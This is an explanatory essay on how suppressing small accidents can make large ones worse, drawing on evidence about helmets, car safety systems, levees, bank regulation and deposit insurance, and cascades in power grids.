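Opponents of compulsory bicycle helmets often say that cyclists who wear them ride more dangerously. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, found 23 studies relevant to this claim. Eighteen did not support it, three had mixed results and two supported it. The two supporting studies came from the same British laboratory, and neither measured how people cycled. In one, drivers left less room when overtaking a researcher who wore a helmet. The other measured risk-taking by having people inflate a balloon on a computer screen.

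The count makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. Sixteen of the studies used surveys or crash records, and many of these found that cyclists with helmets drank less or broke fewer traffic rules, but that may only mean that careful people buy helmets. Just three studies, all in Norway, measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet, and Esmaeilikia and colleagues classify all three as not supporting risk compensation.

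One of the three is open to argument. Habitual helmet wearers rode more slowly without their helmets, while other cyclists rode at the same speed either way. Esmaeilikia and colleagues reply that slowing down without a helmet does not prove that people speed up when they start wearing one. This is a fair point about helmet laws, which affect people who do not yet wear helmets, but it does not settle whether those people would ride faster after years of wearing one.

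Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid. In *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (2024), af Wåhlberg and Dorn combined studies of the system and found reductions of 38% to 75% in the crashes it is meant to prevent, such as rollovers and cars running off the road. But they doubt that the true effect is so large, partly because of how researchers usually measure it. Few studies have data on how far each car was driven, so researchers use another kind of crash, typically rear-end collisions, as a stand-in for time on the road.

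That method can make compensation look like a benefit. Suppose cars without stability control have 100 rollovers and 100 rear-end collisions, and an equal number of cars with it have 50 rollovers and 100 rear-end collisions. Researchers would rightly conclude that the system had halved rollovers. But suppose drivers with the system take more risks in traffic and have 125 rear-end collisions instead of 100. Rollovers per rear-end collision would fall from 1 to 0.4, and the same calculation would show a 60% reduction in rollovers.

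Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue more broadly that police crash records cannot show how a protection changes driving, because they leave out everyone who did not crash. This omission undermines studies that use these records, whether or not they find compensation. Statewide totals, like those Cohen and Einav used, avoid the problem, but researchers can use them only where a law changes at different times in different places.

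### Racing drivers, and when people compensate

The best evidence for compensation comes from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Nobody races drunk, officials postpone races when it rains, and the drivers are professionals who know their equipment's limits. After the star driver Dale Earnhardt died in a crash at Daytona in 2001, NASCAR introduced padded track walls and safer seats. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* reported that over the next five years there were more accidents than before, but injuries fell and no one died in competition in some 3,000 crashes.

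Economists Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit also found that NASCAR drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, though not enough to cancel the benefit. Sobel called this "a win-win situation" because fans like to watch crashes, according to Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007). Pope and Tollison (2010) found in *Rubbin' Is Racin'* that a rule requiring drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk.

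Formula One drivers may once have offset the full benefit of safety improvements by taking more risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. This result covers only one sport during a dangerous decade, but it suggests that people can cancel out an entire safety gain if they have enough reason to take risks.

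Under Hedlund's conditions, whether people compensate for a protection depends on whether they notice it, are free to change what they do, and would gain from doing so. A racing driver has strong reason to compensate because he knows about the new restraint, chooses how hard to take a corner, and earns prize money for taking it faster. A commuter may not know that the steering column absorbs energy, has other cars in the way, and would save perhaps two minutes by speeding. The conditions explain the pattern of results fairly well, although they came after much of the evidence and nobody has a precise way to score them.

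### Building behind a levee

A levee meets all three conditions because residents can see it, flat land near a river is valuable, and owners can build there unless a planning rule stops them. Compensation is much harder to undo behind a levee than on a road, since a driver can slow down tomorrow but a house may stand for a century. It also does not require anyone to become more reckless. A family that would not buy a house on land that floods every few years may sensibly buy one there after the flooding has stopped.

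The geographer Gilbert White described the problem in his doctoral thesis, *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945). Levees prevented minor floods, White found, but they encouraged people to build on the flood plain, so that a flood too big for the levee did more damage. Long dry periods also gave residents a false sense of security, and they prepared less. Researchers call this the *levee effect*. The *safe development paradox* is a broader term that also covers building codes, insurance and other policies that make a hazardous place seem safe enough to develop. (Where insurance encourages building because someone else will bear part of the loss, that is moral hazard.)

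In White's argument, the small accidents are shallow floods, which used to discourage building. Once those floods stop, people build houses that a larger flood could later damage. Whether total damage rises depends largely on how much they build.

Suppose 100 houses stand on land that floods once every ten years on average, and each flood destroys them all. The expected loss is 10 houses a year. The town then builds a levee that floods overtop only once every 100 years on average, and the number of houses behind it grows to 300. The expected loss falls to 3 houses a year, but each flood that overtops the levee destroys 300 houses instead of 100.

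The number of houses would have to reach 1,000 before the expected loss returned to 10 a year. Fewer houses would be enough if each flood also did more damage per house, for example because residents had stopped preparing, or if floods that could overtop the levee became more common. With 300 houses and an overtopping flood every 30 years, the expected loss would again be 10 a year. A small town may also recover from losing 100 houses but not from losing 300. But 200 more households have somewhere to live, and the town may have grown onto the flood plain even without a levee.

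### How much building levees cause

It is difficult to separate the effect of a levee from ordinary urban growth, and this is the main problem in studying it. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023) attempted to do so for the United States in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*. They took thousands of levee systems from a national database and about 70 years of annual land-use maps, aligned the records by the year each levee was built, and compared urban growth before and after construction in both the protected flood plain and the surrounding county.

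*Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* reports that urban growth on the protected land sped up by 62% after levee construction, compared with 29% in the surrounding counties. Not all of the 62% should be attributed to the levees, because growth in the counties sped up too. If growth on the flood plain would otherwise have sped up as much as in its county, the levee made it about 26% faster (1.62 ÷ 1.29 = 1.26). Even that may be too high, because towns tend to build levees where they already expect to grow. In some counties, growth slowed after the levee was built.

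The effect was stronger in the central and western states. It also weakened over time and eventually reversed, perhaps because of laws and regulations on flood-plain development, Ding and colleagues think. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it. Other research also suggests that such development can be limited. Miyuki Hino, an urban planner who worked on two papers about building on American flood plains, told Route Fifty, in *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024), that "it's not as bad as you think" and that avoiding such development is "doable". If planning rules can keep houses off the land behind a levee, a town can have the levee without most of the potential flood damage that building there would add.

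Ding and colleagues measured urban land, which they acknowledge is not the same as flood risk. Much of the literature has the same limitation. Fusinato, Kobiyama and de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 case studies of the levee effect and the safe development paradox and concluded that the evidence "remains fragmented". By their count, about 70% of the studies gave conclusive evidence of one or the other, and only 5% found it absent or mitigated. But 43% of the studies, and 69% of those from 2024 and 2025, looked only at exposure, meaning the people and property in the way of a flood. Fusinato and colleagues argue that growth behind a levee cannot confirm the paradox by itself, because residents may still be prepared. Householders below a dam in Brisbane, for instance, remembered earlier floods and kept taking precautions.

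The 70% is also weak evidence of how often levees have this effect. For an earlier review, *The Safe Development Paradox in Flood Risk Management*, Breen, Kebede and König (2022) searched for papers that used the terms "levee effect", "safe development paradox" or "safety dilemma". Such a search will find studies by researchers who were looking for the effect, usually in places where they had reason to expect it, and will miss most towns that built a levee and then did not grow.

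Flood maps might have an effect like a levee's. American regulators designate land with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year as high risk, and impose insurance and building requirements that don't apply outside that zone. Georgina Sanchez and colleagues found that 24% of the country's developed land lay within 250 metres of the zone's boundary in 2019, according to NC State's *How We Classify Flood Risk*. They expect about 22% of new development up to 2060 to go there too. Sanchez argues that the maps make land just outside the zone seem safe and keep it cheaper to build on. That is plausible, but Americans were building towns beside rivers long before the maps existed, and the 24% figure doesn't show how much of the development is due to the maps.

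Protection can also lead people to make a river more dangerous. In 1924 Japanese engineers completed the Okozu channel, which diverts floodwater from the Shinano River before it reaches the city of Niigata. With less water to fear, the city reclaimed land from the river in the 1930s and 1940s. The reclamation looked profitable when planners assessed it on its own, but it narrowed the channel and reduced the amount of water it could carry. By 1972 the city had needed a second diversion. Ishiwatari, Fukuwatari and Kawasaki (2026), in *Short-term optimization, long-term vulnerability*, put the cost of making up for the lost capacity at 365 billion yen, or about $2.4 billion. They estimate the net loss from the whole sequence at up to 12 trillion yen. The large gap between the two figures suggests that the second depends heavily on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise.

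## Financial stabilization and moral hazard

In finance, the small accidents are single bank failures and mild recessions, and the large accident is a banking crisis that damages a whole economy. Governments and central banks suppress the small accidents with deposit insurance, emergency lending, bailouts and interest-rate cuts. A long calm period tends to leave an economy with more debt, much as a long period without floods leaves more houses on a flood plain. Economists broadly agree that debt can build up while nothing seems to be going wrong, but they disagree about why, and about whether letting more banks fail would help.

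### Minsky's hypothesis

The American economist Hyman Minsky argued that stability itself makes an economy fragile. Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, sorts borrowers by whether their income covers what they owe. A *hedge* borrower can pay both the interest and the principal out of income. A *speculative* borrower can pay the interest but not the principal, and so has to take out a new loan whenever an old one falls due. A *Ponzi* borrower cannot even pay the interest without borrowing more or selling something. (The name comes from a swindler, but Ponzi finance in Minsky's sense need not involve fraud.)

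Take a landlord whose block of flats earns $100,000 a year after running costs, and suppose that the interest rate is always 5%.

| | Hedge | Speculative | Ponzi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the building | $1.2 million | $2 million | $2.6 million |
| Debt | $600,000 | $1.5 million | $2.4 million |
| Interest in the first year | $30,000 | $75,000 | $120,000 |
| Principal due in the first year | $60,000 | None | None |
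| Income left after these payments | $10,000 | $25,000 | −$20,000 |

A bank whose managers remember the last crash lends a landlord only half the value of a block of flats, to be repaid over ten years. Then the flats stay full for years, hardly anyone defaults, and property prices rise, so the bank agrees to a larger loan on which the landlord pays only interest for five years. This leaves the landlord more cash each year, but he will need another loan to repay this one. After more good years, the debt grows until the interest exceeds the building's income by $20,000. The landlord borrows the difference, expecting the building to gain more than that in value.

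The flats earn the same rent as before, but a much smaller shock can now ruin their owner. If property prices fall by 20%, the hedge landlord has a building worth $960,000 and owes $600,000, while the Ponzi landlord has one worth $2.08 million and owes $2.4 million. A rise in interest rates can do similar damage. At 7%, the speculative landlord owes $105,000 a year in interest and becomes a Ponzi borrower without borrowing more. Minsky expected this to happen when a central bank raises rates to fight inflation. Borrowers who run short of cash then try to sell their assets at the same time, and prices collapse.

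The slump reduces the accumulated risk. Mehrling (2015) explains in *Minsky's Financial Instability Hypothesis and Modern Economics* that some fragile borrowers fail and others refinance on sounder terms, which prepares the next expansion. Minsky nevertheless credited government intervention with making a collapse like that of 1929–33 much less likely, and he did not conclude that governments should allow more slumps. He thought that intervention might create a tendency towards inflation.

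### When someone else bears the loss

*Moral hazard* means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. It can occur even when everyone estimates the losses correctly. In the landlord's story, by contrast, no one is rescued, and the landlord and the bank both expect to bear their own losses but underestimate them. Moral hazard also differs from drivers' risk compensation, because a seat belt makes an injury less severe, whereas insurance only changes who pays for it.

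Suppose a bank has $5 million of its owners' money and $95 million of insured deposits. It can make an investment that is equally likely to gain $10 million or lose $15 million. The investment loses $2.5 million on average, but the owners can lose only the $5 million they put in. They therefore stand to gain $10 million or lose $5 million, an average gain of $2.5 million. If the investment fails, the insurer covers the other $10 million of the loss, at an average cost of $5 million. Without insurance, that cost would fall on depositors, who would demand higher interest or take their money elsewhere.

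The distinction affects which policies would work. If a government could convince everyone that it would never rescue banks, this bank would lose its reason to gamble, but Minsky's landlord would borrow as much as before. An accurate forecast of the next crash would do the opposite. It would alarm the landlord, but the bank's owners would still have the same reason to gamble.

### Why banks take the same risks

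Moral hazard can be worse when banks expect a rescue only if many of them fail together. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, start from the fact that a central bank's main tools affect the whole economy, not only the banks in trouble. A cut in interest rates helps those banks, for example, but it also finances projects that should not have gone ahead. Much of this harm is the same whether the cut saves two banks or twenty.

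If an interest rate cut costs the economy $30 billion and each bank failure costs $10 billion, the central bank will cut rates when five banks are failing but not when two are. A bank that takes an unusual risk may therefore fail alone and get no help, while one that takes the same risks as other banks will be rescued along with them. As Farhi and Tirole write, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." In their model, banks choose risks that are as alike as possible, and breaking up large banks doesn't help because ten small banks with the same exposure still fail together.

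A policy of letting single banks fail but rescuing the system does not cure moral hazard, and may encourage banks to copy each other. This is a theoretical result, and bankers have other reasons to copy each other, such as wanting to share in current profits. But it counts against proposals to allow small bank failures and prevent only large crises.

Debt can also build up without a rescue or a mistake. In *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (2014), Brunnermeier and Sannikov describe an economy in which skilled investors run businesses with borrowed money and understand the risks. When the economy becomes less risky, they increase their *leverage*, the ratio of their assets to their own money. They can absorb ordinary losses, but an unusually large one forces them to sell. Their sales push down prices, which forces others to sell too. Lower underlying risk can therefore lead to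 larger swings in a crisis, which Brunnermeier and Sannikov call the *volatility paradox*. Each investor's decision may be sensible, but none has a reason to consider the harm their forced sales would do to the others.

Banks that limit their investments based on recent volatility can produce a similar effect almost automatically. If a bank is willing to lose $10 million on a bad day, and its investments fall by 2% on such a day, it can hold $500 million of them. If markets become calmer and the fall on a bad day shrinks to 1%, it can hold $1 billion. When the 2% falls return, it has to sell half, probably while other banks are doing the same.

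Brunnermeier and Sannikov also consider what happens when investors can protect each other from individual losses, for instance by bundling home loans into securities and selling them. This is close to a pure case of suppressing small accidents, because fewer investors suffer badly when one borrower defaults. In the model, investors respond by borrowing more, and the whole system becomes less stable.

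### Whether crises follow calm

The best-known historical test covers 60 countries and up to 211 years. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, collected monthly share prices, which for Britain and the United States go back to 1800. For each year they worked out whether the market had been more or less volatile than its trend, using only data from that year and earlier. They compared the results with a list of 259 banking crises.

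The level of volatility did not predict crises after adjusting for inflation, government debt and a few other factors, but long spells of unusually low volatility did. The effect was largest for a five-year spell, when each 1% by which volatility fell below its trend raised the probability of a crisis by 1.01%. If both figures are percentage points, as seems likely, the effect is large, because a typical rich country has had a banking crisis about once every 37 years (a yearly probability of 2.7%) and volatility differs from its trend by about three points on average. The effect was smaller for one-year and ten-year spells, perhaps because people need time to grow confident but eventually come to regard the calm as normal.

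Danielsson and colleagues also tested whether debt builds up after calm periods, as Minsky's account requires. Lending rose unusually high after such periods in data from 37 countries since the 1960s, and so did financial firms' leverage in data from 31 countries since the 1980s. Low volatility also worked fairly well as a warning sign. Given one year in which a crisis began and one in which none did, a forecast based on low volatility would rank the crisis year as riskier about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On an older dataset where credit growth had scored 72% by this measure, low volatility scored 80% and the two together scored 85%.

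Danielsson and colleagues did not find a link between calm and crises in every sample. They found none from 1800 to 1913, which they attributed to the small role of stock markets then, and none among 24 rich countries between 1967 and 2006, a sample with few crises. In their main test, only low volatility was statistically significant, but they could not show that high volatility had a smaller effect.

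A more basic limit is that the study does not separate any calm a central bank produced from calm that came from peace, good harvests or luck. It therefore supports Minsky's hypothesis much better than it supports the claim that stabilizing an economy backfires.

### Deposit insurance before 1933

Early American deposit insurance provides a cleaner test of moral hazard. Between 1907 and 1917, eight states passed laws to insure deposits at state-chartered banks. The Supreme Court ruled that federally chartered banks, or *national banks*, could not join, so insured and uninsured banks often operated in the same town. In *Stealing Deposits*, Calomiris and Jaremski (2016) compared how the two groups changed, using banks in neighbouring states without insurance to account for anything else affecting state-chartered banks. Their bank-level data cover 1900 to 1920 and include insured banks from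 Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota.

Insurance raised deposits at insured banks by about 31% and their loans by 25%, relative to the comparison banks. It also left them less able to cope with losses, because their cash fell by about 3.5 percentage points as a share of assets and their owners' capital fell by 2.6 points. The timing makes it unlikely that a local boom caused both the laws and the growth. Nebraska and South Dakota passed laws in 1909 that had no effect until the states revised them, in 1911 and 1915, and deposits did not jump until insurance began.

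Before they had deposit insurance, depositors favoured banks with plenty of capital and avoided those with many foreclosed properties. Once insured, they largely stopped paying attention to these differences. Banks that took too many risks therefore no longer faced the gradual loss of customers that had pressured them to be more careful.

Much of the damage depended on banks having an opportunity to gamble. Crop prices almost doubled between 1914 and 1919, and insured banks expanded most in counties whose crops were booming. In prewar data, insurance reduced the share of assets held in cash by only 0.4 percentage points, although it already reduced capital almost as much as it did later. Prices collapsed after 1920. All the insurance schemes suspended operations during the following decade, and depositors lost money in every insured state except Texas.

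Other researchers have found weaker effects of deposit insurance. Felipe Aldunate (2015), using a similar method, found that insured banks attracted more deposits but did not take more risks or fail more often. Calomiris and Jaremski reply that his study covered only three pairs of states, with one year before insurance and one after. Chung and Richardson (2006) found no link between insurance and the total number of bank closures in the 1920s, though a larger share of closures in insured states came from mismanagement.

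The schemes were also badly designed, with very low premiums, loose supervision of banks and no state guarantee. They are good evidence that cheap insurance with a tiny fund encourages risk-taking, but weaker evidence about well-run schemes. In Kansas, where banks could choose whether to join, the effects were generally milder.

### Crises and economic growth

Some of the risk-taking that ends in a crisis may be worthwhile. Rancière, Tornell and Westermann reported in 2008 that countries with occasional financial crises had grown faster in the long run than countries with steady lending. Their standard example was Thailand, which had open financial markets and a severe crisis but still grew faster than the more closed India. They measured the *skewness* of credit growth, which becomes negative when a few abrupt contractions interrupt otherwise normal lending. In 58 countries between 1961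 and 2000, a one-unit decrease in skewness was associated with about 0.22 percentage points more annual growth per person.

*Systemic Crisis and Growth Revisited* (Steinkamp and Westermann, 2018) added ten years of data, extending the sample to 2010. The estimate fell to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant. By then, India had overtaken Thailand. The link still held in countries that had opened their financial markets but enforced contracts only moderately well. In the original theory, firms in such countries struggle to borrow because lenders doubt they can collect, and taking on the risk of a crisis lets firms invest more.

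Steinkamp and Westermann warn against crediting the crises themselves with the growth, since both come from taking risks. Their result means that a regulator who eliminates financial risk may also reduce growth somewhat, and any comparison of the harms should include that loss. The result does not support letting banks fail on purpose.

### The case for preventing bank failures

A small bank failure can make larger failures more likely, unlike a small forest fire, which uses up fuel. A failing bank sells its loans and bonds at low prices, which reduces the value of similar assets at other banks. Firms that depended on it lose their credit and may default on their other debts. Depositors at other banks start to wonder whether their own money is safe.

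Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 that fear alone could ruin a sound bank. A bank might have 100 depositors with $1,000 each, and loans that will bring in $110,000 over the next few years but would sell for only $70,000 today. If a few depositors withdraw their money, the bank can pay everyone. If they all withdraw at once, it runs out of money after paying 70 of them, and the other 30 get nothing. Anyone who expects the others to run should therefore run too, even if they know the loans are good. Deposit insurance removes the reason to run, and in this model it costs nothing because the bank never fails.

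The strongest historical argument for rescuing banks comes from the early 1930s. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, while the Federal Reserve did little to stop the panics. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that the failures deepened the Depression by shrinking the money supply. Ben Bernanke later added that the failures destroyed lenders who knew their local borrowers and whom other banks could not easily replace. If this is right, preventing the early failures would have made the large accident less likely, with no trade-off between avoiding small failures and avoiding a large one.

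Recent work by Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner challenges part of this case. *Failing Banks* (2026) studies most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024, about 37,000 in all, of which more than 5,000 failed, according to the Richmond Fed. The failed banks had typically suffered growing losses and come to rely on expensive funding, and a few simple figures from their published accounts predicted failure well. The same was true of banks that failed after runs before deposit insurance existed. *Bank Failures* (2026), a review of the evidence by the same authors, concludes that creditors recovered so little from these banks that most were probably insolvent anyway.

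A study of failed banks cannot show how many banks survive a run, so the same economists used a language model to search old newspapers for runs, whether or not the bank failed. The search found 3,984 runs between 1863 and 1934, according to Blockworks' *It's a wonderful bank*. More of these runs ended in survival than in failure, and even among banks with very weak finances, only 59% failed. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) reports that strong banks survived by proving they were sound, getting help from other banks or temporarily suspending withdrawals.

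These findings are strong evidence against the idea that panics often destroy sound banks, but much weaker evidence that weak banks can safely fail. Runs on weak banks led to much larger falls in local lending and manufacturing than runs on strong ones. A bank that was insolvent in 1932 might also have been sound in 1929 and lost its money because earlier failures had ruined its borrowers. Its accounts would look just as bad as if it had been weak all along. Some of the strong banks survived because other banks helped them, which is also a form of rescue.

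### Keeping the protection without the gambling

Regulators have several ways to protect depositors while giving banks less reason to gamble. *Capital rules* make owners put up more of their own money. If the bank in the earlier example had $15 million of capital instead of $5 million, its owners would bear the full $15 million loss. The investment would then cost them $2.5 million on average, so they would turn it down.

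Brunnermeier and Sannikov point out that a fixed minimum capital requirement may have little effect in good times, when banks are comfortably above it, and then force them to cut back in a downturn. They favour rules that make banks build up capital in good years and let them draw on it in bad ones. Supervisors also use stress tests, which estimate how much capital a bank would lose in an imagined recession. A minimum alone achieves little if it is too low, and the insured banks of the 1910s held little more capital than their minimum required.

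*Insurance premiums* could discourage the same gamble if the insurer charged for the risk. A fair premium would be $5 million, which would turn the owners' average gain of $2.5 million into an equal loss. But it is difficult to spot the gamble beforehand. The early state schemes made little allowance for risk and based their premiums on deposits or capital, so safe banks paid for risky ones. Many of the larger and probably safer banks switched to national charters, leaving the funds with fewer and riskier contributors. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which has insured American deposits since the 1930s, has charged riskier banks more since 1993. Its fund is still small compared with what it insures. The policy brief *Stealing Deposits* (Jaremski and Calomiris, 2017) puts the fund at $75 billion in 2016, against about $7 trillion of deposits.

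A *resolution regime* allows some banks to fail and is meant to limit who gets hurt. The authorities can take over a failing bank, often during a weekend, and sell it or wind it down while insured depositors keep access to their money. Shareholders lose their investment first, and creditors other than insured depositors may lose money after them. In principle, the small accident still happens, but the losses fall on the people who took the risk and do not spread.

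Such a regime works best when only one bank is in trouble. If many are, the authorities may decide that imposing losses on creditors is too dangerous, and banks that expect this have the incentive that Farhi and Tirole describe. The two economists propose limiting banks' short-term debt in advance or, equivalently, making banks hold more assets that they can quickly turn into cash. Banks that can meet their own cash needs in a crisis put less pressure on the central bank to rescue them.

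### The rescues of 2023

In March 2023 the American authorities had a few days to decide how much to protect banks and their depositors. Silicon Valley Bank, in California, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the FDIC's insurance limit of $250,000 per customer. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. On 12 March they closed Signature Bank in New York and guaranteed all deposits at both banks in full. The Federal Reserve also offered other banks loans against certain bonds at face value, even if the bonds would have sold for less.

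The authorities removed senior managers and did not protect shareholders, so the rescue gave bank owners little encouragement to gamble. But a large depositor, such as a company that had kept millions in a badly run bank, lost nothing, and other companies now have less reason to check where they put their money. Calomiris and Jaremski found the same lack of checking in the insured states a century earlier. The emergency loans also fit Farhi and Tirole's theory, because many banks had lost money on the same kinds of bonds and the loans were open to all of them. A bank that had made an equally bad bet on something unusual could have expected less help.

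Research on the episode mostly agrees with the historical work on weak banks. The teaching notes *Bank Runs and Failures* describe a 2024 study in which Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner found runs on 22 banks. Banks short of capital or ready cash were more likely to suffer a run. The banks that failed that March had suffered large losses on their bonds, so they were already weak before the runs. But most of the 22 survived, and nobody knows how many would have failed without the guarantee and the loans.

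If published accounts predict bank failures as well as Correia and colleagues find, regulators can identify weak banks without letting one fail first, but they need to act on what they know. By the autumn of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's accounts showed unrealised losses on its bonds about as large as its capital. The bank did not try to raise more capital until March 2023, the day before the run.

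## Critical and highly optimized systems: why robust designs can be fragile

Large accidents in forests, on flood plains and in banks have identifiable sources, such as dead wood, new houses or debt. Physicists and engineers have looked for a more general explanation of why some systems have many small failures and a few enormous ones. One theory is that certain systems drift on their own into a state where failures of every size occur. Another is that designers protect a system well against common shocks and so leave it exposed to rare ones. Under both theories, fewer small failures can go together with worse large ones, but the two theories give different reasons for this and imply different remedies.

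### The sandpile

Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed the first theory in 1987, using an imaginary pile of sand. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (Marković and Gros, 2013) describes how it works. Grains fall one at a time onto random squares of a board. When a square has four grains, it topples and passes one to each of its four neighbours. A neighbour that already had three then topples too, and the avalanche continues until no square has more than three. Grains that go over the edge are lost. The next grain falls only after the avalanche has stopped.

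At first little happens, because most squares are nearly empty. The sand builds up until grains fall off the edge about as fast as they arrive. After that, another grain may move nothing or start an avalanche that crosses most of the board. Nobody has to adjust the pile to keep it in this state. *Self-organized criticality* is the tendency of some slowly driven systems to settle into a state where failures of every size occur.

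A system is "critical" when each failure causes one further failure on average. If each causes only half a further failure, one initial failure leads to an average of two in total. If each causes 0.9, the total is ten, and if each causes 0.99, it is a hundred. Above one, a cascade may continue until everything has failed. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, explain why a sandpile on a network settles at the critical point. In their simulations, a point with three neighbours is equally likely to hold zero, one or two grains. A new grain therefore topples it one time in three, and it sheds three grains when it topples, so each moving grain sets one more in motion on average.

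Simkin and Roychowdhury point out in *Re-inventing Willis* that mathematicians had studied this kind of spreading since the mid-nineteenth century. The idea that a system could reach the threshold by itself may have been new.

At the threshold, the sizes of avalanches follow a power law. Suppose a system has had 1,000 failures of size 1 or more, and failures become ten times rarer whenever size increases tenfold. About 100 of them will be of size 10 or more, ten of size 100 or more, and one of size 1,000 or more. If failures instead became ten times rarer with every 10 units of size, a failure of size 100 would be about ten billion times rarer than one of size 1, and nobody would need to plan for it.

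A power law also affects which failures do most of the harm. In the example, failures between sizes 10 and 100 are a tenth as common as those between 1 and 10, but they are ten times as large, so both groups do the same total damage. If large failures were any more common than this, they would do most of the damage.

### How a power grid could drift towards its limit

When a power line fails, its electricity shifts at once to other lines, some of them far away. If one of those overloads, safety equipment disconnects it, and the load shifts again. In August 2003, a cascade like this cut power to 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

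Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, argue that ordinary commercial and engineering decisions keep grids near the point where such cascades can spread. A company with plenty of spare capacity has few blackouts, so it makes economic sense to carry more electricity on the same lines. Demand also grows, and as spare capacity shrinks, blackouts become more frequent until the company has to strengthen its grid. The grid therefore stays near a level of loading that nobody chose, much as the sandpile settles at its own slope.

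Suppose small blackouts begin when a grid's lines carry an average of 80% of their capacity. The power company strengthens lines whenever this happens, so loading stays near 80%. It then installs software that reroutes power and prevents small blackouts until loading reaches 90%. Customers stop complaining, the company postpones new lines, and demand grows until loading settles at 90%. Small blackouts are no more frequent than before, but when a major line fails, neighbouring lines have half as much spare capacity to take on its load.

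Small blackouts are useful in this story because they pressure the company into paying for stronger lines. The software removes that pressure without replacing it.

Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2004), in *Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems*, built a simulated grid to test whether the process could work. In it, demand grows, engineers respond to failures and companies add generators. When a line fails at random, its power shifts to other lines, which may overload and fail too. Dobson and colleagues report that simulated grids of this kind move to a critical point, and that an upgrade that makes blackouts rarer at first can eventually make large ones more frequent. They caution that only some ways of suppressing small blackouts might have this effect.

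### What the blackout records show

Blackout records fit the theory reasonably well. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, studied 15 years of North American blackouts and found that large ones were about as common as a power law would predict. Blackout sizes were also moderately correlated over long periods. They got similar results when they analysed a simulated sandpile in the same way.

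Dobson and colleagues also collected estimates from Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. They describe each power law by an exponent, which is larger when big blackouts are rarer. If damage is proportional to size, an exponent of 2 means that blackouts in each tenfold range of sizes do the same total damage, as in the example above. The estimates run from 1.3 to 2.0, so large blackouts seem to do at least as much total harm as small ones, which is a good reason to worry about them whatever causes the pattern.

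A power law is weak evidence of criticality. Marković and Gros warn that over a limited range of sizes, a power law is hard to distinguish from other curves that also allow for very large events. When other researchers re-examined supposed power laws with better statistics, some turned out to be different curves, and for others a power law was only one of several possibilities. Even a true power law could have another cause. City sizes roughly follow one, for example, so the sizes of blackouts that cut off whole cities could too. Ódor, Papp and colleagues (2023) mention this possible explanation in *Improving power-grid systems via topological changes*.

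The records also do not show whether suppressing small blackouts makes large ones more likely. To find out, researchers would need grids that adopted the same measure at different times, as American states did with seat-belt laws, and records long enough to count rare events. The closest evidence is a finding by Hines and colleagues, quoted in *For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010), that large American blackouts did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006 despite efforts to prevent them. This is consistent with the theory, but it could also mean that the efforts were too weak. The claim that suppression backfires on power grids therefore rests almost entirely on simulations.

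### Links between networks

A design that reduces small cascades can also be the wrong choice for limiting large ones, even if no company neglects its lines. Brummitt and colleagues showed this with two sandpile networks of 2,000 points each. Every point had three neighbours in its own network, and some also had a link to the other network. The researchers varied the share of points linked this way, dropped two million grains, and counted the cascades.

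| Cascades | Share of points with a link that works best |
|---|---|
| Small, within one network | None |
| Medium, within one network | None or all |
| Large, within one network | About 7.5% |
| Largest across both networks | None |

A few links between two networks help each avoid its largest cascades because the other can absorb some of the load. Increasing the links from almost none to 7.5% made a cascade 70% less likely to topple more than half of one network. With more links than that, each network receives too many cascades from the other. Each link also lets a point hold one more grain of sand, so more sand can build up and fall.

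A network owner who wanted only to reduce small cascades would cut every link to the neighbouring network and lose its help in a large cascade. If the owner instead cared only about large cascades at home, adding links would help, but it would slightly enlarge the worst cascades across both networks. When Brummitt and colleagues moved existing links instead of adding new ones, the worst combined cascades barely grew, so the extra load from added links seems to be the main cause.

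The best number of links between two unequal networks may differ for each network. When the points in one network had three neighbours and those in the other had four, the first did best with links to the other at about 5% of its points, and the second at about 30%.

Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge that their sandpile model does not follow the laws of electricity. When they repeated the simulation on maps of two real power grids in the southeastern United States, joined by eight lines, extra links again reduced the largest cascades in a single grid. Their result is best read as a warning against judging a design by its number of small failures, rather than as a target for how many lines engineers should build.

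Simulations that model electricity more realistically also suggest that new lines can help or hurt. Ódor and colleagues added lines to a model of the European grid with more than 13,000 points. The additions helped when the grid was near the point where its generators begin to fall out of step. Away from that point they didn't help, and some made cascades larger. These larger cascades are an example of *Braess's paradox*, in which adding a route to a network makes the whole network perform worse.

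### Ways to reduce small and large blackouts together

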